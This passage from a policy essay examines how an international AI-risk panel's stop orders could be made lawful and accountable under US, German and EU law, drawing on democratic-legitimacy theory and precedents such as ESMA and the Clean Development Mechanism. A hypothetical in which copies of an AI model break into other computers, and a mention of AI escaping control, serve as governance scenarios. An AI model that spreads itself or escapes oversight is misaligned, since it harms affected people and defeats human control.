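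Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide itself. It told the EPA to follow the treaty's phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter. If the parties had later sped up the phase-out, the EPA would apparently have needed a new law to follow.

### What Congress can delegate

American scholars disagree about how much lawmaking power Congress can give to international bodies. Edward Swaine argued in 2004 that the constitutional objections are weaker than they look, partly because such bodies disperse power that a treaty would otherwise concentrate in Washington. Curtis Bradley was more worried, and in 2003 proposed that courts presume an international body's decisions have no direct effect in American law. A drafter can avoid most of this dispute by having an American official turn each decision into an order under an American statute.

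That statute must still satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, which forbids Congress from giving away its power to make laws. The doctrine is lenient, as the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) shows. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect enough money from phone companies to bring basic services to poor and rural customers. The justices upheld the scheme by six votes to three because Congress had made clear the general policy and the limits of the FCC's power. Congress had described the services as an "evolving level", which the majority thought almost inevitable when technology changes. A law requiring an agency to stop AI models that meet stated criteria for catastrophic risk would probably pass the same test.

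The FCC also relied on a private company to estimate the costs. The justices accepted this because the company only made recommendations and the FCC could change them, regardless of how often it did.

An American agency could probably use a treaty body's findings in a similar way, but the FCC appointed the company's board and approved its budget. The United States would not have that control over the treaty body. The agency would also need real freedom to reject the body's findings, and the more freedom it has, the less other countries can rely on the American promise to obey them. Drafting can reduce this conflict between the treaty and the Constitution but cannot remove it.

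Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the limits on delegation are looser in foreign policy and national security, which would help an AI treaty. But he objected to giving broad powers to officials whom the president cannot fire at will. The legally safest person to issue stop orders is therefore a cabinet member, who is also the most exposed to political pressure.

A president might try to avoid Congress by basing a stop order on an existing emergency law, but *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) makes that risky. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly when it grants powers of great economic importance (King, Farah and Clark, *Supreme Court wields doctrine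 that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*, 2026). Justice Kavanaugh had written eight months earlier that the court had not applied this doctrine to foreign policy, but a stop order would still be safer under a law written for the purpose.

Even a clear law cannot authorise what the US Constitution forbids. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Scher and colleagues note that the government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a ban violates free speech. Restrictions on publishing AI research would raise the same issue. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the government could bring chips into declared facilities by using its power to take private property, but it would have to compensate the owners.

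### German conditions for treaty committees

German judges pay more attention to whether voters can influence the people who decide. About 193,000 people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court about CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada. They objected partly to its Joint Committee, in which representatives of the EU and Canada make binding decisions by mutual consent. The committee can change many of the protocols and annexes, which make up most of the agreement.

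In October 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) let the German government agree to apply CETA provisionally, but set three conditions:

- The provisional part had to cover only matters that were indisputably the EU's responsibility.
- The committee's decisions needed enough democratic backing until the court gave its final ruling. One way to provide it was for all EU governments to agree on the EU's position beforehand.
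- Germany had to be able to end the provisional application by itself.

The government obtained declarations to this effect, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2022) accepted them and rejected the complaints. But it repeated its doubts about the committee. Germany has no seat on it, and EU governments normally set the EU's position by a qualified majority, so the others could outvote Germany. The text was also unclear about whether the parties had to approve changes to the annexes. Because of the declarations, the judges did not have to decide whether the committee would otherwise violate the constitution. They linked the problem to democratic principles that the German parliament cannot remove even by amending the constitution.

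Agence Europe (2024) reported that three German organisations lodged another complaint about the committees in January 2024. The court may have become more flexible. *Breaking with Lisbon* argues that it now accepts EU citizens, and not only the peoples of the member states, as a source of the EU's democratic legitimacy.

A body of experts looks harder to justify under the CETA rulings than the committee does, because its members would take no instructions from any government. Germany would have a stronger case for joining if the experts could only apply limits that governments had set, and if Germany had a say in every change to those limits. But requiring unanimity among the 27 EU governments would make the limits hard to change. If each government independently supported 95% of proposed changes, all 27 would agree on only about a quarter of them.

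Germany may also need a two-thirds majority in parliament to ratify the treaty. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law approving a European patent court because it lacked the votes of two thirds of all members of parliament; only about 35 had been present. The rule covers bodies that supplement the EU or are closely tied to it, according to the court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 13 February 2020* (2020). A global AI panel might not be covered, but a two-thirds vote would remove the doubt.

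### EU agencies, from scrap metal to short selling

EU law adds its own limits, which date from the Coal and Steel Community. The Community's High Authority had let two private-law bodies run a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the levy it had to pay, and the Court of Justice ruled in its favour in 1958. The Court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, which courts could check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion over economic policy.

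For decades, the ruling discouraged the EU from creating powerful agencies. But after the 2008 financial crisis, EU lawmakers gave the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) the power to ban short selling in an emergency. (A short seller sells borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back more cheaply.) Britain argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion, but the Court of Justice upheld the power in January 2014. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or stability that national regulators had not adequately dealt with. It also had to consult other authorities and review each ban at least every three months.

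This is probably the best European precedent for an emergency order by a technical body. But ESMA is an EU agency, so EU lawmakers can change its powers and EU courts can annul its decisions, which they couldn't do with a treaty body. The EU would be in a stronger legal position if the European Commission turned the experts' order into a decision under EU law.

### Drafting around these limits

The drafter's first precaution is to address decisions to states and leave it to them to bind companies. The 2025 draft does this for most duties, such as the ban on large training runs, but Article IV does not specify whether pause orders go to the government or the developer. Article IX requires each party to have an agency that can punish banned research, but Article IV contains no such requirement for pause orders. Going through governments delays each order by at least a few hours, and a company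 with a slow government gets more time to comply than its competitors.

Each country then needs an implementing law. If Congress adopted the treaty's limits as they stood on a certain date, as it did for methyl bromide, the law would be constitutionally safe but soon out of date, because a fixed FLOP limit loosens every year. Congress could instead adopt all future changes automatically, which would be fast and keep countries under the same limits, but a court might strike the law down. A reasonable compromise is for an American agency to review each change and adopt it within thirty days, though American companies would follow a different limit from everyone else until it did.

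The implementing law should also repeat the treaty's criteria for a stop order. Delegated powers are easier to defend under both the American nondelegation doctrine and the ESMA ruling if they have clear limits. Shared criteria also make enforcement more uniform, though courts in different countries may still interpret them differently. However, collecting evidence for each criterion can delay an order, and the criteria may not cover a danger that nobody foresaw.

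Governments could give their parliaments a month's notice before a vote to change an annex. This would cause no delay if it ran alongside the month's notice that governments themselves receive. A two-month period would delay each change by another month. If some parliaments rejected changes, countries would end up with different limits. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, the US Congress has been unable to cancel an executive decision by a simple vote of one chamber. It would have to pass a new law, which the president could veto. Emergency orders cannot wait for any parliament, so governments should report them to their parliaments afterwards.

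Finally, companies need access to a court in their own country. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a regulation freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN Security Council had listed as a supporter of terrorism. The regulation carried out the Security Council's decision, but the judges still insisted on Kadi's right to defend himself, and nobody had shown him the evidence. Such review can leave an order in force in one country and not in another. The treaty can reduce this inconsistency by asking each party to send all such cases to one of its own courts, with short deadlines, and to keep orders in force unless that court suspends them.

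### A stop order in California and Paris

Suppose a company in California and another in Paris supply the same AI model, and copies of it have begun breaking into other computers. The chair of the panel orders both companies to disconnect the model. The United States and the EU have already passed laws that implement the treaty and include its criteria.

| Time after the chair's order | Company in California | Company in Paris |
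|---|---|---|
| At once | The panel sends its order and evidence to the US Commerce Department | The panel sends them to the European Commission |
| 6 hours | Officials finish checking the evidence against the American law | Officials finish checking it against the EU regulation |
| 12 hours | The secretary of commerce orders the company to disconnect the model or pay daily fines | The Commission issues a decision with the same terms, which binds the company without a French law |
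| 18 hours | The company disconnects the model | The company disconnects the model |
| 2 days | The panel votes to continue, and the secretary extends the order to thirty days | The Commission extends its decision to thirty days |
| 5 days | The company asks a federal appeals court to suspend the order | The company asks the EU's General Court in Luxembourg to suspend the decision |

Neither company can argue that the panel has no power over it, because each has received an order from its own authorities. The Commission already has part of the power it would need. The EU's AI Act lets it require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but the act mainly covers models already on the market.

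The path is most likely to fail between the sixth and twelfth hours. The president could tell the secretary of commerce to find the evidence insufficient, and the panel could not overrule that finding. The company's opponents could sue the secretary for ignoring the American criteria, but probably not for ignoring the panel. Other countries would have to respond under the treaty, for example by restricting chip exports.

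The American law could instead put the panel's order into effect automatically unless the secretary objected within twelve hours. The secretary's inaction would then be less of a problem, but the arrangement would be easier to challenge. The FCC's rules also treated its charge as approved after fourteen days of silence, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted this because the FCC had already reviewed the figures. The panel's order would be harder to defend if the secretary had not yet read its evidence.

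The Commission could hesitate too, and it might lack the power to act if the model belonged to the French army. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the panel would have to send that order to the French government, and France would need its own law to carry it out.

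## Making the body answerable to the public

Each company in that example can ask a court to review the order against it. A nurse in Senegal who thinks the panel should never have permitted the model has no such court, and she cannot vote out anyone who made the decision. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability as a right to hold people to standards, judge whether they have met them, and penalize them if they have not. By that definition the nurse cannot hold the panel to account, although her government might do so for her. Political theorists disagree about whether accountability through governments is enough.

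### The case that experts would answer to nobody

In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that they can't. Democracy requires citizens to have real influence over decisions, and citizens already struggle to influence their own government's foreign policy. He expected them to have even less influence over international organisations, which are more distant and have no competing parties to explain the issues and offer a choice.

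Dahl is probably right that a panel of experts would be undemocratic, but an undemocratic body can still have a right to give orders. Voters do not elect the judges of the US Supreme Court or the people who run the European Central Bank, yet most supporters of democracy accept the authority of both. Dahl does show that delegation makes decisions less democratic, and governments should weigh that loss before they delegate.

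*The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Lerner, 2018) objects specifically to global authority over catastrophic risks. Before people can vote, they need to know who may vote and how to count the votes. The US Constitution of 1787 settled such matters in detail, while plans for "democratic governance" of the world tend to offer phrases such as "inclusive participation". Without clear voting rules, nobody can identify the majority or show that officials have ignored it.

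Lerner also thinks that accountable national governments deal with grave threats more decisively. One of his examples, the Manhattan Project, is a poor example of accountability to voters because they did not know it existed. Even Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The scientists answered to their superiors, but a treaty body can have superiors too. Lerner's other example, NASA's search for dangerous asteroids, is better because Congress openly funds and supervises it. It is still an imperfect guide to controlling dangerous technologies, because one country can look for asteroids without asking a rival to stop doing anything.

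A single institution also risks groupthink. Lerner calculates that if ten independent teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. This is a good argument for having many laboratories work on vaccines or AI safety. Restrictions are different, because if ten countries regulate a dangerous technology separately and each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is also 65%, and one failure may be enough for a catastrophe. A treaty could get some of the benefit of independent teams by having two teams assess each important case without seeing each other's work.

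Lerner's most serious worry is tyranny. Officials who believe they are saving humanity may override anyone who disagrees, and modern technology could give them the means. He warns against overstating this danger, but suggests that an unaccountable world authority might itself be a global catastrophic risk. A panel that has no police and can act only through national governments is far from being such an authority. A panel that held the licence codes for the world's AI chips would be much closer, because it could shut down a country's data centres without anyone's help. If governments ever adopt such codes, they should divide them among several bodies.

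### The case for indirect control

Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, replies that critics compare international bodies with an ideal democracy that exists nowhere. Citizens have little time for politics and know little about most issues, so democracies hand some decisions to courts, central banks and drug regulators. Moravcsik argues that people who accept such bodies at home should also accept an international body that does similar work under similar controls.

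He gives three reasons why insulated officials can sometimes represent the public better than a vote would. They know more about technical subjects, and they can protect individuals from a hostile majority. They can also resist small groups with a large stake in a decision, which usually lobby harder than the public because each member of the public has less at stake. All three reasons could apply to AI, where a handful of companies would gain a great deal from loose rules. However, those companies would also lobby the panel, and influencing twelve people would be cheaper than influencing a parliament.

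Moravcsik's main example is the European Union, which he found no less democratic than its members. Elected governments control most of its decisions. At the time, new laws needed between 70% and 100% of the governments' weighted votes, and EU revenue could not exceed about 1.3% of the members' combined economic output. The EU employed fewer people than a modest European city and relied on national officials to carry out most of its rules.

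A treaty panel would share some of these limits, including a small staff and budget. But Moravcsik's confidence in the EU depends heavily on the broad agreement the EU needs before it can act, and an emergency order requires no such agreement. His argument is therefore a better defense of letting governments vote on limits in an annex than of letting eight experts stop a company.

Follesdal and Hix make a more basic objection in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*. They argue that even a minimal democracy needs a contest over who leads and what policies they follow, that the EU lacks one, and that good outcomes would not replace it. For the panel, this means citizens must be able to campaign for a different level of risk and have some chance of getting it, which they could do if governments set the level and parties could make it an election issue. Campaigning to change the experts'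 judgment of a particular air filter would be pointless.

Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, defends regulators that do not answer directly to voters, because they make a government's promises more believable. But he sees a drawback that economists' models of delegation usually leave out. Governments can transfer their powers to an independent body but not their legitimacy, so the body has to earn its own.

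American regulators answer to the public through procedure. They work under laws that define their powers, write rules to limit their own discretion, hold hearings and give reasons that a court can check. Majone found that European regulators in the 1990s were often both less independent and less accountable than American ones. British regulators had an incentive to explain as little as possible, because a court could not easily review reasons they had never given. The first head of Britain's river authority resigned, allegedly after a minister had pressed for lenient treatment of a textile firm near the minister's constituency.

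When ministers influence a regulator in private, the public cannot tell whom to blame. A treaty should require the panel to publish every message in which a government tries to influence a case, after removing any secrets. This would make the panel more independent and governments more accountable.

Independent bodies also claim to see further ahead than politicians. *The crisis of long-termism* argues that this claim looks increasingly outdated in the EU, where institutions that promised to pursue distant goals now work amid volatility and emergencies. An AI panel could have the same trouble if it spent most of its time on break-ins and stop orders. It may need separate staff for long-term risks, whom the chair cannot reassign to urgent work.

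### More than the consent of states

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) argues that the consent of the states that ratified a treaty does not give the treaty body a right to rule. A dictator's consent cannot make the body legitimate, because the dictator has no legitimacy to give. The consent of democracies is worth more, but a weak democracy may join only because staying out would be ruinous, and people in other countries have not consented at all. Giving everyone in the world an equal say is not feasible, because there is no global public that debates common problems.

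Their alternative combines several tests. Democracies that respect their citizens' rights should normally continue to consent, which they might do by periodically reaffirming the treaty. The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights, and it must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide as well. It must also do roughly what it promises. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food under sanctions, failed this last test badly. Officials were supposed to control the money, but more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

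Outsiders usually cannot tell whether an institution passes these tests unless it gives them usable information. Buchanan and Keohane therefore require it to justify its more controversial policies in public and to let critics respond. People must also be able to challenge the terms of accountability, such as whose interests count. The World Bank, for example, has long been closely accountable to its largest donors, but this does little for farmers whose land a project will flood.

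China is a hard case for this standard. The panel could not provide its main benefit without China, but the Chinese government's consent would add little legitimacy because Chinese citizens did not elect it. The panel would have to earn its legitimacy in other ways, mainly by reasoning openly and treating people outside the great powers fairly.

### What acceptable risk leaves to citizens

Wilson wants a treaty that reduces catastrophic risks to "an acceptable level". Governments could set that level as a number and leave the experts to apply it, but they can misjudge what the number implies. A one-in-a-million yearly chance that a laboratory releases a deadly virus sounds tiny. If 1,000 laboratories each carry that risk, the chance of a release somewhere is about one in a thousand per year, and nearly 5% over fifty years. Many people who would accept the risk from one laboratory would reject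 a nearly 5% chance of a release.

Governments should therefore set a limit on the total risk worldwide and then decide how to divide it. If the limit is one in 100,000 per year, 1,000 laboratories could each have a risk of one in 100 million, or 100 laboratories could each have a risk of one in ten million. The experts can say which of these is achievable, but whether Brazil or Belgium gets one of the 100 laboratories is a question of fairness.

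Some choices look technical but depend on values. Suppose two equally good biologists estimate a laboratory's yearly risk at one in 100,000 and one in ten million. The ordinary average of their estimates is about one in 200,000, which exceeds a limit of one in a million. The geometric average, which forecasters often use for small probabilities, is exactly one in a million, so the laboratory passes. A panel could become much stricter or more lenient by changing its method of averaging, and few outsiders would notice, so the annex should specify the method.

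The experts would still judge whether the biologists were equally good, whether both had overlooked the same weak door seal, and whether a cheaper precaution would work as well. Citizens should decide how much total risk to run, who may benefit from it, and what to pay the people it harms.

### Whose voice counts

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, but an AI that escapes control or helps someone make a virus could kill people in all of them. Under the "all affected principle", anyone significantly affected by a decision should be able to take part in it. Koenig-Archibugi points out in *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics* that the most consistent reading of the principle seems to give virtually everyone in the world a say on any proposal. This would be absurd for a new bicycle tax, but it is close to right for a catastrophic risk, which could affect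 almost everyone. Even so, it is impractical for eight billion people to vote on every training run.

Grant and Keohane distinguish two models of who may hold power to account. In the "participation" model, the people affected by a decision may do so, and in the "delegation" model, those who granted the power may. World Bank officials feel closely supervised because they answer to governments, while campaigners consider them unaccountable because they do not answer to the poor. Both descriptions are accurate, so demanding "more accountability" will not settle the argument. An AI panel would face the same dispute, because the US and Chinese governments could punish it in many ways and a nurse in Senegal in almost none.

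No voting system solves this. If every state has one vote, the 97 smallest members of the UN form a majority with roughly 3% of the world's people. If votes are allocated by population, India and China together have about 35% of the votes and the United States about 4%. If votes are allocated by computing power, the countries that create most of the risk control the rules. Requiring separate majorities of countries with large data centres and of the others, as suggested for the annex, is a reasonable compromise for setting limits.

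Campaign groups might speak for people whom governments ignore, but they are unelected. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that an oil installation Shell planned to sink in the Atlantic contained 5,000 tons of oil. Shell abandoned the plan after a huge campaign, and Greenpeace later admitted that the figure was far too high. An AI panel should let such groups submit evidence and bring complaints, but it should check their evidence as carefully as a company's.

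### A board that nobody could appeal against

The Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism offers the best record of a treaty body making frequent decisions about individual businesses. It registered more than 7,800 projects, such as wind farms and landfills that capture methane, and issued over two billion credits, each for one tonne of carbon dioxide.

The procedure was fast and fairly open. A developer hired a private auditor, who put the plans online for thirty days of public comment. If the auditor approved, the board's registration became final within weeks unless a government involved in the project or three of the board's ten members asked for a review. Observers could watch most meetings. But companies and neighbours who objected to a decision could not appeal to anyone else.

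In 2009 the parties asked the board to propose a way to appeal against rulings that rejected or altered a project. One option in a draft from UNFCCC, the UN's climate secretariat, was to allow appeals when the board had overlooked or clearly misread an important fact. The parties then took over the talks, and by December 2012 they had a draft text, UNFCCC's *Procedures, mechanisms and institutional arrangements for appeals against the decisions* (2012), which would create an appeals body. But the word "approval" was still in square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators have not agreed on.

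Without that word, a company could appeal against a refusal, but villagers could not appeal against the approval of a dam. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, complained that November in *Recommendations to the SBI-37 on Appeals Against the Decisions of the CDM* (2012) that both developers and affected people lacked clear remedies. The issue was still on the agenda in May 2016, when the group submitted *Recommendations for appeals against decisions of the Executive Board* (2016). The parties never created the appeals body.

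A grievance process could have helped people affected by the Barro Blanco dam in Panama. The board of the Clean Development Mechanism, the UN's carbon-offset program, registered the project in 2011 despite objections from Indigenous Ngäbe communities whose land it would flood. Panama's government withdrew the project from the program in 2016, when the reservoir was already filling.

An appeals body for refusals alone might have made the board worse. Suppose the board refuses 50 good projects and approves 50 bad ones, and appeals correct 80% of the errors that reach them. If only refused companies can appeal, 10 good projects remain refused and all 50 bad ones remain approved. The board would also learn that only refusals cause trouble. A panel that issues AI permits would have the same incentive to approve projects unless outsiders could challenge its approvals too.

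Board members were also unhappy, because the Kyoto Protocol gave them no immunity and they worried that companies would sue them personally. A treaty could protect experts from such lawsuits and in exchange give companies and neighbours a proper way to appeal the panel's decisions. An appeals procedure is much easier to adopt before a body's decisions have made some people rich. The Paris Agreement's new carbon market adopted a procedure for appeals and complaints in 2024, while it was still approving its first methods.

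### What each tool costs

Grant and Keohane list seven ways to hold powerful bodies in world politics to account. Superiors can discipline their staff, governments can supervise an organisation, and funders can withhold money. Courts can enforce the law. Investors and consumers can take their business elsewhere, other organisations can refuse to cooperate, and a bad public reputation is itself damaging.

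Here is how the usual proposals for an expert panel fit that list.

| Tool | Main source of pressure | Delay to a decision | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Public reputation | None, if they follow the decision | The evidence, without dangerous details |
| Comment period | Public reputation | 30 to 60 days | The planned rule, before it applies |
| Appeal panel | Law | None, unless it suspends the order | The evidence, at least in summary |
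| Inspector general | Supervision | None | Findings; the inspector sees everything |
| Parliamentary hearings | Supervision and reputation | None | General policy, with secrets in closed session |
| Citizens' assembly | Public reputation | Six months to a year | The risks and choices in general terms |
| Renewal of the mandate | Supervision | None until the vote | The panel's record over several years |

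A comment period is better suited to a new rule than to an order against one laboratory. Waiting thirty days for comments does little harm if the rule is a FLOP limit that would loosen by at most 16% in that time. The greater danger is that developers rush to start large runs before the new limit applies. The panel can prevent this by applying the limit to every run that starts after the proposal is published.

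The body should read public comments for information and not count them as votes, because comments can be faked in bulk and AI makes this easier. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received about 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including more than seven million sent by one college student.

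An inspector general could check the panel without giving away its secrets. The World Bank has had an Inspection Panel since 1993. People who think a project has harmed them can ask it to investigate whether the bank broke its own rules, and it reports to the bank's governing board. An inspector for the AI panel would need access to every file, a separate budget and the right to publish. But the inspector should not be able to stop an order, because that would create a second regulator.

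A committee of legislators from perhaps thirty countries, rotating among the parties, could hold hearings to question the body's chair. Separate hearings in nearly two hundred parliaments would take up all of the chair's time. The president of the European Central Bank already appears before a committee of the European Parliament four times a year, and members can ask hard questions although they cannot dismiss the president. Some legislators on the treaty body's committee would come from parliaments that never challenge their own governments, which would make the hearings less useful, but they would still have some value.

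In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people chosen by lottery spend time studying a question with expert advice, then make a recommendation. In 2016 and 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends on abortion. Most members recommended a much more liberal law, and in a 2018 referendum 66% of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban. A similar assembly could consider how much catastrophic risk the world should accept, though participants from many countries would need interpreters, and some would need protection from their governments. Governments could reject the assembly's recommendation but should have to explain why.

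Regular renewal of the mandate is the most dangerous tool on the list. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the team concluded that the Syrian government had carried out a deadly sarin attack. Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate, and it shut down in November. If an AI panel needed American and Chinese approval every five years, its members would have the next renewal in mind whenever they judged a company from either country.

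The treaty could require a review every six years, at which two thirds of the parties could change or end the mandate. Otherwise, the mandate would continue. This would let democracies reaffirm their consent, as Buchanan and Keohane suggest, without allowing one offended government to close the panel.

Other scientific bodies can also put pressure on the panel. The panel could publish numerical forecasts, such as a 20% chance that a model will break into a computer system within a year, and let outsiders score them. If it gave that figure for 100 models and only two broke in, people would have good reason to doubt its next estimate. The scores would show whether the experts usually overestimate or underestimate risks, but they would be of little use for judging forecasts of extinction, which nobody could score afterwards.

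### What people say they would accept

Reformers often assume that the public wants more say in international decisions. According to *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, many proposals assume that citizens cannot participate enough in global policymaking and that its results do not serve them. Several research teams have tested what people want by describing different institutions to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers.

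Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg (2019) ran such an experiment in four countries in different parts of the world. They varied how an international organisation made decisions and what it achieved, and both affected whether people considered it legitimate. People cared about expertise and effectiveness as well as democracy and fairness. More aspects of decision-making mattered for economic organisations than for those dealing with security or climate. These findings are mildly encouraging for a panel of experts, but they suggest that competence alone would not be enough.

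Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli (2024) asked over 40,000 people in 17 countries about a world government. When they described it as democratic and limited to global problems, most people supported it in almost every country, but not in the United States. Americans are therefore the hardest public to persuade, and their country has the most important AI developers. But a world government is a much larger idea than an AI panel, so people who reject a world government might still accept a panel.

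Americans seem to want somebody to restrain AI. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such restraint, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. But people who support such a rule may not support foreign experts enforcing it, especially when a stop order disconnects a product they use every day or a Chinese scientist casts the deciding vote.

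### Act first, explain afterwards

Most accountability need not slow the panel down. Grant and Keohane distinguish it from checks and balances, which require officials to get someone else's agreement before they act. Accountability comes afterwards, although officials who expect it may behave better from the start. In an emergency, the panel could therefore act alone for a few days, as long as others can later see what it did and impose consequences.

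Suppose inspectors find that a university laboratory has modified a bird flu virus so that it spreads easily between mammals, and that the laboratory's air filters are failing. The panel cannot publish everything they found, because the details would help someone else make the virus.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The chair orders the laboratory to stop, through its government |
| 1 | The panel announces the order and gives the inspector general the complete file |
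| 3 | The panel votes to continue the order |
| 5 | It publishes its reasons, leaving out the changes to the virus |
| 10 | The inspector reports whether the missing passages are really dangerous |
| 12 | The laboratory appeals, and people living nearby join the case |
| 25 | Three appeal judges decide whether the evidence justified the order |
| 30 | The parties vote on whether to confirm it |
| 180 | The inspector publishes a full review |

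The panel could also publish a digital fingerprint of the file on day 1. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but changes if anyone edits them. If the panel later added a better reason for its order, the judges would notice.

The inspector's check on secrecy matters because officials can cite real dangers to hide ordinary mistakes. In 1953 the US Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and apparently revealed nothing about the secret equipment on board.

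The laboratory must be able to answer evidence it cannot see. In some security cases, British courts appoint a special advocate, a lawyer who may read the secret file and argue for the person concerned but usually cannot discuss its contents with them. That restriction is a serious handicap, but it would be a smaller one here, because the laboratory's scientists made the virus and already know most of the secrets. The neighbours would need the advocate more because they don't have that knowledge.

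If the judges rule for the laboratory, the order should end unless the parties publicly decide to keep it and pay for the laboratory's losses. The Security Council has accepted a similar rule for people on its list of supporters of al-Qaida and Islamic State. Since 2011, when its ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the name comes off after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep it or one of the committee's members refers the case to the full council. Yassin Kadi, the businessman who had won in the EU's Court of Justice, left the list this way in 2012.

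The judges should also assess each order by what the experts knew on day 3 and whether they reasoned sensibly from it, not by what happened later. Suppose a temporary stop is worthwhile whenever the chance of a catastrophe is at least 10%. If the panel issues ten orders when the chance is exactly 10%, all ten will be correct, even though about nine will stop something harmless. Companies may find this hard to accept, since about nine of them will have lost money with no visible benefit.

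Somebody still has to face a consequence when the panel reasons badly, but governments should not dismiss a member over one decision. Grant and Keohane describe officials of this kind as trustees, whom others judge on whether they did their duty rather than whether they followed instructions. The penalties can therefore fall mainly on the panel as a whole. The panel could have to pay compensation from its own reserve, or its chair could lose the power to act alone until the parties restored it. For example, after two unjustified orders in a year, every new order might first need the panel's vote. This would slow the panel by perhaps a day in the next emergency, so the parties would have reason to use this penalty sparingly.
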